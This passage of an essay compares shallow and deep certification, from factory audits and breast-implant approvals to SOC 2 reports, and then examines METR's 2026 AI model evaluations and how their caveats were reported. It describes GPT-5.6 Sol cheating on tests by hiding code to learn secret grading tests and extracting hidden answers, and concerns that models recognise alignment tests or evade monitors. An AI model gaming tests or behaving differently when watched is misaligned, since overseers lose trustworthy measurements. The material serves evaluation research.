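The factory's main customer was the German retailer KiK. KiK's *Factory Fire in Karachi* (2014) says the company placed its orders in good faith and points to the "ambitious" SA8000 certificate. It also says an independent auditor examined the factory four times, most recently in December 2011, until there were no fire safety problems left to correct. KiK clearly took the certificate as further evidence of safety. But it was already buying from the factory and had reason to present itself as misled, so this doesn't prove that it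 would have acted differently if it had known who did the audit.

RINA did lose some business. Within five days of the fire, it voluntarily suspended all its SA8000 audits in Pakistan, though the suspension covered only that standard and that country. Social Accountability International and its accreditation body later stopped certifiers from subcontracting there. Both said RINA was solely responsible for the decisions at the factory, while RINA said the government had failed to follow up inspections. When several organisations support one certificate, each may lose less if the certificate fails than a single certifier would.

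### Breast implants and the missing gel

In the European Union, the maker of a high-risk medical device must get approval from a notified body, an organisation that a government has designated to assess such products. The maker can then put the CE mark on the device and sell it. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, used the German certifier TÜV Rheinland.

In 1997, TÜV approved PIP's quality system, meaning its procedures for designing, making and checking products, and it later renewed the approval several times. In March 2004, TÜV also certified PIP's silicone implant design, which specified a gel from the American supplier NuSil. But PIP had been filling implants with its own unapproved gel since October 2002. French health inspectors discovered this in March 2010, after TÜV's auditors had visited repeatedly over more than seven years.

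*Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (Cour de cassation, 2023), a ruling by France's highest court for civil cases, describes a clue in PIP's purchasing records. In 2004, PIP bought no NuSil gel but made about 20,000 of the implants, as many as in the previous three years combined. PIP deleted its purchases of unapproved gel from the database but did not add fake purchases of NuSil gel to replace them. TÜV's auditors had checked the purchasing department during their visits.

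TÜV argued that comparing purchases with production would have been complicated, because an auditor would have had to separate this gel from many other raw materials, work out how much each type of implant needed, and allow for existing stock and cancelled orders. The French judges thought a whole year without a purchase was an obvious anomaly, and said the auditors could simply have asked the supplier how much gel it had delivered. An unannounced visit would also have exposed the fraud, because PIP's employees hid the unapproved gel only when they knew an audit was coming.

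None of these checks would have taken long. TÜV visited PIP many times over the years but did not independently check what PIP told it. An AI evaluator could likewise miss a hidden model if it spent months with a company's documents but never compared them with another source.

### What TÜV had promised to check

The courts disagreed for years about whether TÜV had a duty to look for such a fraud. A French court found it liable in 2013, but an appeals court cleared it two years later (Medical Xpress, *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare*, 2015). TÜV maintained that its task was to inspect the manufacturing process, not to check the implants themselves.

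In 2017, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine a manufacturer's business records. But if they had evidence that a device might not meet the rules, they had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil their obligations. *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* (Mezher, 2017) notes that the court did not decide whether TÜV had broken this duty.

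The appeals court in Aix-en-Provence ruled against TÜV in 2021. The court's summary said that the mismatch between gel purchases and implants had been visible for several years and warranted further investigation, especially surprise visits (Cour d'appel, 2021). In February 2023, the same court ordered TÜV to pay 13 women an average of €16,555 each, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023).

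Three months later, the Cour de cassation upheld the finding that TÜV had been at fault but overturned part of the 2021 judgment. The appeals court had held TÜV responsible for implants marked from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and the auditors should have noticed the discrepancy in November 2004. The Cour de cassation called this contradictory and sent the remaining questions to a court in Lyon. French rulings in January and June 2024 again accepted that the certifier could be liable for not carrying out inspections that might have revealed the defect (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac 2025, *Product Liability and Safety 2025*).

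German courts reached the opposite result. By November 2023, they had dismissed the last claim, after more than 240 decisions in TÜV's favour, according to TÜV Rheinland's *PIP breast implants* (2023). The company also points out in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) that French criminal courts treated it as a victim of PIP's fraud.

A patient had little chance of knowing what the certificate committed TÜV to do if judges in two countries could disagree about it. But the court records do not establish what patients believed. Some may have thought TÜV had tested the implants, while others may never have heard of TÜV and trusted their surgeon.

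TÜV also argued that the implants' performance had not revealed the fraud. It cited a report by French health authorities that found about 0.04% of PIP's silicone implants had ruptured between 2002 and 2007, a rate similar to other manufacturers', and that ruptures increased only in late 2009. If that is right, TÜV could not have faced reputational pressure during those years, because surgeons and patients saw no failure to blame it for. The later lawsuits were expensive and embarrassing, but legal costs are a poor measure of how many manufacturers switched to other certifiers.

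### A stricter seal and an auditor that collapsed

A certifier can give evaluations of different depth different names. BBBOnLine, a programme of the Better Business Bureau, sold two seals for websites. Its Reliability seal had about 50,000 members and involved relatively little scrutiny of each one. For its Privacy seal, evaluators examined the application in detail, and the website also had to belong to a local bureau and have a satisfactory record on complaints.

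Edelman found that 3 of the 287 popular sites with the Privacy seal were untrustworthy, or 1.0%, compared with 2.5% of sites without it. At that rate about seven of the 287 would have been untrustworthy, so the difference could be due to chance. Sites with the Reliability seal were somewhat less trustworthy than those with the Privacy seal. The two names therefore seem to have marked a real difference, as defenders of labelled tiers would hope, but Edelman did not test whether shoppers understood it.

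BBBOnLine, the stricter seal programme, eventually closed to new applicants. Its website reported only 631 certificates, and applicants faced delays. Price was probably not the main obstacle, since its top fee of $7,000 a year was slightly below TRUSTe's. Websites could get a better-known seal elsewhere with less effort, and keeping the tiers distinct did not create enough demand for the stricter one.

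Arthur Andersen is the clearest case of a certifier that lost its business. It was one of the five largest accounting firms in the world and had approved the accounts of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in December 2001 after hiding large debts. Andersen's employees had destroyed documents about Enron, and prosecutors charged the firm with obstructing justice. Many clients left, and within a year the firm had stopped auditing public companies in the United States. The Supreme Court overturned its conviction in 2005.

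Andersen's clients could move to four similar firms, and their shareholders had all seen Enron fail. Concern for reputation should work best in these conditions. But the criminal charge makes it hard to tell how much of Andersen's loss came from the poor audit. Andersen was also selling full audits, so its fall is better evidence of the penalty for a failed audit than of readers confusing light work with thorough work.

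Cases like these are a biased sample, because people usually investigate a certificate only after a disaster. Suppose that five of 10,000 certified factories have a fatal fire, compared with 20 of 10,000 similar factories without a certificate. The certified factories have a quarter as many fatal fires, but a newspaper could still run five stories about inspectors who approved an unsafe factory. Almost any inspection also looks careless once people know what the inspector missed.

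The bias can also make certifiers look better than they are. If French inspectors had not visited PIP in 2010, its certificates might still have counted as successes. Edelman's study is more informative than the famous failures because it compared hundreds of certified sites with uncertified ones, including sites that had never been in the news. But it was not an experiment, so it could not show what would happen if the same certifier worked under different rules.

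### Auditors who no longer depended on the factory

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran such an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, which they report in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat required many industrial plants to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution. Each plant chose its own auditor and paid the fee. The researchers worked with the state's environmental regulator and randomly placed about half of 473 plants under a different system for two years:

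- Each plant received a randomly assigned auditor and could not choose another.
- The auditor received a fixed fee from a central fund, set high enough to cover proper measurements.
- Independent technicians repeated a random sample of the auditor's measurements, a procedure called back-checking.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to those of the technicians.

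The researchers also took measurements at plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that only 7% of these plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the soot and dust from their chimneys, but the researchers found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the legal limit, which suggests that some were falsified. Across all pollutants, about three in ten of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit.

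The new system cut these false passes by about 80%, which would leave roughly six in every hundred readings. With false reports harder to get, plants had more reason to clean up, and their pollution fell by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

This experiment is strong evidence about incentives, because it assigned plants to the new system at random. Some audit firms worked under both systems and reported more honestly for plants under the new one, so a lack of skill does not explain the false readings. The experiment is much weaker evidence about abbreviated work, because auditors in both groups had the same official task and neither group offered a shorter version of it.

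The depth of the audits may still have played some part. An auditor who makes up a reading also saves the cost of taking one, and the higher fee removed an excuse for making readings up. The experiment changed assignment, payment and back-checks together, so it cannot separate their effects. It also did not test whether officials or the public had believed the old reports. If the regulator knew that most of them were worthless, it would have given them little credibility.

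Back-checks would be easier to adopt in some AI evaluations than in others. A second team could repeat a sample of tests on a public model within days. It would need the company's permission to repeat a review of internal records, and the records might have changed since the first review.

### One date or several months

Companies that store other firms' data often buy a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant assesses how they protect it. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the rules. The report comes in two types, and audit firms now sell both alongside AI certification.

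In a Type 1 report, the accountant gives an opinion on whether the company's controls are suitably designed as of a particular date. In a Type 2 report, the accountant also tests whether the controls worked over a period, commonly three to twelve months.

Suppose a payroll company requires that employees who leave lose access to its systems within a day. For a Type 1 report dated 30 June, the accountant would check that the rule exists, that it makes sense and that the company has put it into effect. For a Type 2 report covering January to June, the accountant might also choose 15 of the 60 people who left and look up when their access ended. If three could still log in a week later, the report would list those cases as exceptions. The Type 1 opinion could be correct even if the company often broke the rule.

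Many companies advertise only that they are "SOC 2 compliant", without giving the type. Some write "SOC 2 certified", although the accountant issues an opinion, not a certificate. Companies usually show the full report only to customers who sign a confidentiality agreement. A large customer can ask for a Type 2 report before it signs a contract. Someone who sees only the badge on a website can't do this, and the experiments on drug labels give little reason to expect that person to guess what is missing.

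A company may have an honest reason to start with a Type 1 report. If it has only just introduced its controls, it has no six-month record for an accountant to test, and a Type 1 report is more useful to customers than the company's own assurances. Type 2 reports can also be narrow, because the company chooses which of its systems to include and whether to cover subjects beyond security, such as privacy. A Type 2 report on one product may therefore contain no information about another.

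## What short AI evaluations miss, and whether readers are told

People who doubt a ten-day test of an AI model rarely have a deeper assessment to compare it with, whereas a customer who doubts a Type 1 report can ask for a Type 2 report on the same company. METR's work in 2026 allows a few partial comparisons, and it also includes a short test that produced three very different scores from the same data.

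### Three scores from one test

In June 2026, METR tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. METR estimates this by giving the model software tasks of different lengths.

Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In some tasks, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the secret tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's score depended on how METR treated these attempts.

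| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | More than 270 hours | None given, because the tasks are unreliable at this length |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. The interval for the middle estimate runs from less than two working days to more than five working years. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement.

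The rule for counting cheating can greatly change the result. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, completing three honestly, cheating on five and failing two. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, which is METR's usual rule, 60% if METR drops the five tasks, and 80% if cheating counts as success. The model's time horizon is shorter than these tasks under the usual rule and longer under the other two. Dropping the cheating attempts also left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks.

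After its own measurement failed, METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

All three scores come from one evaluation, so the spread between them doesn't measure what METR lost by working quickly. With more time, METR might have closed the loopholes, reworded the tasks (it believes that wording affects how often a model cheats) and run them again. But even an evaluator with plenty of time would have to decide how to score a model that cheats.

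METR also described a problem that more days of the same testing would not solve. Sol misbehaved fairly openly, which METR found reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would notice worse behaviour too. If a later model misbehaves less, it may have improved or it may have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks that telling these apart requires deep access to the company's internal systems, which an ordinary test before release does not provide.

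A simpler problem with short tests of other models is that the models complete too many of the tasks. METR wanted to quickly establish an upper limit on Claude Mythos 5's abilities but could not. The model solved some tasks that every public model METR had previously evaluated had failed. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but said that a more confident assessment would need more time, more tests and more information from Anthropic.

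During a limited period in March 2026, METR tested an early version of another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview. It estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had reported for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities were becoming harder to measure.

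In such cases, the evaluator needs harder tasks more than it needs more time. Writing and checking these tasks takes a lot of work before the test begins, so a well-prepared evaluator may learn more in ten days than an unprepared one does in two months.

### Short and deep work on the same company

METR has assessed an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 at two very different depths, although it did not plan this as a comparison. In the shorter assessment, METR tested the model through an API and recorded its observations on 23 September 2026. METR notes in its summary of that test that the same version appears as "Model 3 Early" in its high-access assessment of Anthropic.

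The high-access assessment took far more work. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

METR reached similar conclusions in the short test and the long assessment about whether AI could do Anthropic's research by itself. After the short test, METR thought Mythos 5.2 was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, but it was uncertain. After the long assessment, it reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, though researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that this might change soon.

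This agreement is some evidence that a short test can give the right answer to a broad question. But METR's staff had already been at Anthropic for six weeks when METR wrote down its observations from the short test. Even if METR kept the evidence separate, the deeper project may have influenced its judgement of the model.

Only the deeper project could show how quickly Anthropic was progressing. METR estimated that since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on an index of many benchmarks had been rising at 1.9 times their earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

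METR had already considered a similar question in its ten-day evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. One of the two claims it tried to assess was whether AI had dramatically accelerated Anthropic's research during that model's development. In the model's system card, Anthropic said its internal measures did not show that AI had caused a sustained doubling of the pace of development, and that external testing was consistent with this.

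Six weeks later, the high-access assessment allowed a more precise estimate. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9 and AI caused 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7. The same calculation at the ends of the confidence interval gives 1.4 and 2.4. This treats benchmark progress as a measure of the pace of development, and METR's 80% is a guess. Anthropic's statement that there was "no sustained doubling" may therefore have been correct. But a reader could take it to mean a 10% speed-up, and would probably react differently on learning that the estimate was 1.7 and the true figure might be above 2.

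Anthropic's August *Risk Report* is a cleaner test of what access adds, because the company wrote public and private versions. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. Its central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two.

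METR read the private version and calculated from one of its leading indicators that the pace had increased by a factor of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its review of that section, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold, apparently a doubling of the pace.

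A reviewer who saw only the public report could have criticised its reasoning, but could not have known that the private version was less certain. METR's October review of the misalignment section had this limit.

With enough access, a short exercise can also reveal more than a long one. METR's three-week attacks on the monitoring systems at Anthropic and OpenAI each found new vulnerabilities, as METR reports in its list of updates. Testing the companies' public models through an API, for however long, would not have exposed those weaknesses. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny.

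### Early access to GPT-4

Telling readers about such limits has been difficult since GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. OpenAI gave early versions of the model to the Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team later became METR. The team looked for dangerous abilities, including any that would help the model seek power.

ARC could not fine-tune the model, which means training it further for a particular task, and it never had the version OpenAI released. That version had a longer context length, so it could take in more text at once, and it was better at solving problems. OpenAI acknowledged in its system card that these improvements were relevant to some of the factors that had limited the earlier versions' power-seeking abilities. It also said that ARC would need to test the final model and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could make a reliable judgement.

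OpenAI had therefore stated the main limits plainly and in the right place. People still became confused about METR's role, so METR published *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* by May 2024. In it, METR wrote, "We should not be considered to have 'audited' GPT-4 or Claude," and said it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything.

METR described both exercises as informal pilots or research collaborations that did not provide meaningful oversight. Confidentiality agreements covered all the work, so METR had neither a right nor a duty to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody had formally agreed that the results would affect the decision to release the models. METR also said it lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation.

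The episode is good evidence that a well-written caveat in a system card does not prevent misunderstanding, but weaker evidence that the misunderstanding caused harm. METR mentions "some confusion" without saying who was confused or how many people were, and it does not identify an official or buyer who would have acted differently if they had understood. METR corrected the record itself, as the argument from reputation predicts, but perhaps more than a year later.

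METR's website still doesn't make the difference obvious. The list of model evaluation reports in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* gives "GPT-4 and Claude" the same format and "Partnership" label as Opus 5.5. METR does explain above the list that it conducts such evaluations partly to pilot arrangements for outside evaluators. The word "audit" is also being used again, as in January 2026, when Brundage and colleagues counted a different METR review among the first AAL-1 audits.

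### What a developer could keep out of print

Since GPT-4, METR has gained more freedom to publish what it finds, but its agreements still vary widely. The exercises below are in order of publication.

| Exercise | The developer's rights over publication |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 and Claude, March 2023 | METR had no right to disclose its findings outside the companies |
| Review of Anthropic's February report on automated research, May 2026 | Anthropic could redact sensitive information or veto the whole review |
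| *Frontier Risk Report*, May 2026 | Companies could redact their own private information or leave without being named, but could not veto the public report |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | OpenAI had to approve METR's post |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Anthropic could review and edit METR's draft, and METR signed off on the final text |
| High-access assessment of Anthropic, November 2026 | Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had done so |

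METR opens its post on Sol by saying that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve it. According to a footnote, the two sides had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential information. METR says the review did not change its conclusions or tone, and that it remained free to publish anything based only on information that was now public.

But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on private information. METR therefore warned that nobody should treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability". It had given much the same warning about GPT-4, though it had since gained enough access to see Sol's raw chain of thought and learn about incidents inside OpenAI.

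Companies could withdraw from the *Frontier Risk Report* without METR mentioning it, provided they had not yet approved the release of any private information. METR calls this silent exit. The published report covers four companies, and readers cannot tell whether a fifth took part and withdrew because it disliked what METR was finding. Farhi and colleagues model this problem of hidden rejections. Nothing METR has published suggests that any company left.

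METR also admits that its need for good relationships with the companies influenced the report. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. It tried not to invite comparisons between companies and set a fairly high bar for objecting to redactions. METR stands by its conclusions. Any careful writer drops claims that are weak and largely irrelevant, but an evaluator with a right to the same access would have had less reason to drop the unflattering ones in particular.

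Even though METR had deeper access in its assessment of Anthropic, the company still controlled some of what METR could share. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but not most of its best evidence. Anthropic said it made the redactions to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists several other disclosures. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety work and improving its models, but Anthropic dropped this part midway, before METR reached a conclusion. A member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic during this period or earlier, received an offer and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the team member's work.

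These disclosures are unusually frank, and they count against the idea that METR presents its evaluations as more than they are. They also show why depth and independence need separate labels. METR saw far more at Anthropic than in any ten-day test, but the public had to take more of its conclusions on trust.

### Where the caveats went

A caveat on the evaluator's page protects people who hear about the evaluation from the developer or the press only if those sources repeat it.

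eWeek reported the caveats on Sol's score well. Its July 2026 article on the test, published five weeks after METR's post, gave all three estimates and said that METR considered none of them robust. The article added that the test did not show that Sol could reliably do 270 hours of human work. It also reported that OpenAI had provided the benchmark results behind METR's broader conclusion.

eWeek did not mention that OpenAI had to approve METR's post, or that METR had warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. Its headline was about the uncertainty over the score, which made a better story than a contractual detail like the approval right. The Decoder's headline was likewise about METR's difficulty in measuring Mythos Preview, and its article reported the limited testing period and the wide interval.

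In the executive summary of its system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic said that "external testing by AI safety researchers at METR" had produced findings consistent with its own assessment of the model's risk. The sentence omits the caveat that METR based its assessment mainly on information from Anthropic.

METR did some testing, so the sentence isn't false, but much of the evidence presented as outside confirmation had come from Anthropic itself. Most readers would take the sentence to mean that METR had gathered its own evidence and reached the same conclusion. METR's full text, later in the card, explains how the assessment worked. This is a clear case of borrowed credibility because someone who reads only the summary would give the assessment more credit than the work supports.

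METR called its evaluation of Opus 5.5 preliminary. It said the work was not meant to verify whether Anthropic had complied with any threshold in its policies, and that the summary did not assess the model's alignment.

Anthropic cited the external testing in the system card's executive summary, under the heading of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the precautions it will take as its models become more capable. The sentence about the testing has no caveats and does not name METR, so a reader could easily conclude that outsiders had checked whether the model complied with the policy.

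The introduction to Anthropic's public announcement, *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), says that external evaluators, including METR and a group called Frontier Design, tested the model before release. The next sentence reports the model's record result on Anthropic's own alignment test. The introduction does not say what METR tested or for how long. Both sentences are accurate, but a customer who read them quickly might think METR had helped establish that the model was well aligned.

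Nobody has shown that customers thought this, but the experiments on drug labels suggest that the wording would mislead some readers. Anthropic could have prevented the misunderstanding by adding half a sentence saying that METR's ten-day test covered only AI research abilities.

News summaries can leave out the caveats of deep evaluations too. The Associated Press covered the high-access assessment of Anthropic in a story republished as Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). Its one-sentence summary says that Anthropic is developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year ago, according to "an independent monitoring group". The summary doesn't tell readers that METR's estimate applied to well-specified tasks, or that METR would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times.

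Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, wrote that AI research at Anthropic had accelerated by about 1.9 times, "potentially up to 3x". This gives the top of METR's range but omits the bottom. Mowshowitz used the figure to object to Anthropic's decision that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed one of its thresholds for AI autonomy. That threshold is near a twofold acceleration, so the objection depends heavily on the omitted lower end of the range.

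Even a short article can tell readers about an evaluation's limits. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, which takes about two minutes to read, Lorica (2026) covers the same assessment and reports that METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems, that Anthropic redacted much of the best evidence, and that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers. Lorica also warns that the findings may not apply to more complex work in the real world.

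These retellings are too few to show how often caveats disappear in general. Writers outside the company often kept the uncertainty about a result. The retellings most often omitted who had supplied the evidence, what the evaluators had left out, and who could have stopped publication.

### A review of one section can still be harsh

In one section of its February 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed that section and agreed with the conclusion, but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it. This criticism suggests that METR does not lend its name to developers too easily, even when it does only a partial review.

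Opus 4.6 scored too highly on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for them to be informative, so the company's evidence came mainly from a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most sceptical answer available was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%.

That answer could conceal a lot of risk, because all 16 employees would have ticked the same box whether they put the chance at 40% or at zero. METR recommended adding an option for chances below 1% or letting people write in any percentage.

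METR also objected to how Anthropic handled the replies. Five employees did not choose "Unlikely" at first, so Anthropic contacted them to clarify their answers. It then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But one of the five had never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. METR had seen only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. It was still concerned that following up only with people who gave worrying answers could bias the result.

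The survey's wording may also have encouraged reassuring answers. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, employees were told in the survey that it was a main input for "ruling out" a higher risk level. The key question was in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

Anthropic had reasoned that the risk was low because the model could not fully automate AI research. METR's most important objection, which did not depend on the survey, was that AI could speed up research dangerously before fully automating it. For example, AI might write all the code, run all the experiments and analyse all the results while people only chose the direction.

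These criticisms had some effect. METR wrote a second version of the review to reflect the corrections it expected Anthropic to make, including a clearer account of the missing answer. It still recommended reading the original version, so readers could learn about the fault even after the correction. Anthropic had the right to veto publication but did not use it.

The review is strong evidence that narrow work can be critical, but weaker evidence that quick work can be, because METR began in early March, published in May, and had private documents, including the survey questions. We also see only the reviews that developers have allowed METR to publish, so we can't infer from Anthropic's restraint what a less tolerant company would have done.

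METR had already been critical in March 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage people's work. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was "very low but not negligible", but thought several supporting claims were weak without further analysis and experiments. It was most concerned that the model might have recognised Anthropic's alignment tests and behaved better during them. METR knew of some minor misbehaviour that those tests had missed, and suspected there was more.

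Someone who read only the conclusions of METR's two reviews of Opus 4.6 would learn that METR agreed with Anthropic, but not that its reasons came partly from outside Anthropic's reports. On automated research, METR said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. It was reassured by its own evaluations and by the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research. On sabotage, it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, a record that an evaluator with ten days before a release would not have.

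## Rules that would keep light and full evaluations apart

METR usually stated the limits of its work, but people who repeated its findings often left them out, so better caveats alone won't prevent borrowed credibility. Proposed rules address several other causes, including labels that hide how much work an evaluator did and evaluators' dependence on the companies they judge. The main laws and commitments on outside evaluation still specify little about how thorough the work must be.

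### Laws and commitments in December 2026

The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The accord originally had no deadlines, but according to Stan, the six companies now have until 31 December to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

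The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, assigns the team and the auditor to monitor "model safety". An auditor could do that by reading a company's quarterly reports or by spending months with its engineers, and the commitments do not specify which.

*The FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives, is much more detailed and would require two kinds of outside review. A large developer would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its own safety framework. A very large one, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years, would also have to retain an independent verification organisation (IVO), a government-licensed private body that would judge whether the developer's precautions are adequate.

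Suppose a company's framework requires it to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons. The compliance auditor would check whether the company ran the test. The IVO would also ask whether the test was good enough and whether the company responded properly to the result.

The bill would give an IVO access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and require it to report at least every six months. A Commerce Department official would have 180 days after the bill became law to write the "minimum requirements for assessments," which could greatly affect how deep the assessments go. States could not easily make up for weak requirements, because the bill would bar them from imposing new third-party auditing duties on developers for catastrophic risk (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Section-by-Section Summary*, 2026).

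The bill has made little visible progress. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows that the House referred it to two committees on 23 July and lists no later action as of September. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that one of the bill's sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, had been pushing for a committee vote that month. If the bill has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

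California's SB 813 could have protected developers from some lawsuits if they were certified as meeting the standards of a private body accredited by the state's attorney general. The bill failed this session, according to the Institute for Law & AI's essay *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*. Connecticut has gone further with a pilot scheme in which the state may approve up to five independent verification organizations. Their certificates would help companies in court without completely shielding them.

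The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test models that pose systemic risks, meaning large-scale dangers such as help with biological weapons. A company may, however, go ahead without outside evaluators if it searches early and finds none who are qualified, though it must account for the added uncertainty. It may also skip outside evaluation of a risk if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed.

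The second exception requires a company to show that the new model creates no materially different risk scenarios and scores no higher than the earlier model on relevant lightweight benchmarks. The company must also know of no other difference that would increase the risk. This saves outside evaluators from repeating work on a slightly changed model, but it makes a deeper test depend on the result of a light one. If the benchmark is so easy that both models score 98%, the new model could be far more capable without scoring higher.

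| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Does it specify depth? |
|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Voluntary, with six signatories | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill before the House | Partly: it covers access and how often to report, but leaves the minimum requirements for assessments to later regulations |
| SB 813 | Failed | It would have left standards to an accredited private body |
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary, in use | Partly: evaluations must be rigorous and evaluators need appropriate access, but the Code does not explain in practice what access is appropriate |

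### Putting the limits in the name

The simplest way to help readers tell a light evaluation from a full one is to give each level of work a different name. The AI Assurance Levels would use numbers. An evaluator could also use a description, such as "ten-day API test of AI research abilities". A journalist can easily leave out a caveat in the fourth paragraph of a report but will usually give the evaluation some kind of name.

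Such names have a mixed record. The "sf" mark on ratings of structured products identified the kind of product but not how carefully anyone had checked it. A numbered level such as AAL-1 has a similar weakness, since few readers would know what it leaves out. The students who read about limited assurance discounted it too little even though they knew which level it was. A plain description should work better than a number, though nobody seems to have tested this for AI evaluations.

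Evaluators may also fear that labeling a light evaluation as light will make useful work look second-rate. Public rules on which level of evaluation each model needs would reduce the stigma that Farhi and colleagues predict.

An evaluation's name cannot describe every important limit, so a second proposal would require evaluators to state what they did not check. Patrick Sullivan of the audit firm A-LIGN, interviewed in Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?*, says that "a clean description of the target of evaluation is noticeably absent" from current practice. Sullivan's example is an "AI audit", which might examine a company's governance or look for bias in its system, two very different jobs.

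*Best Practice*, guidance that the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science issued in July 2026, says evaluators should define what they are measuring and acknowledge what they have excluded. They should also record the model's version, its settings and whether its safeguards were on. The UK's AISI, a member of this network of public AI institutes, expects that agreeing on methods will make evaluations easier to compare.

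A test's total size can be misleading. Evaluators often adjust their prompts to get the best performance from a model, and if they do this on the questions used for the final score, the score will be too high. The guidance therefore suggests reserving 20% to 30% of the questions for the final score. With 200 questions, an evaluator might use five for early exploration, 145 for adjusting the prompts and 50 for the score. If the model gets 80% of those 50 right, the margin of error is about 11 percentage points either way, which is wider than a reader would expect from a label that said only "200 questions".

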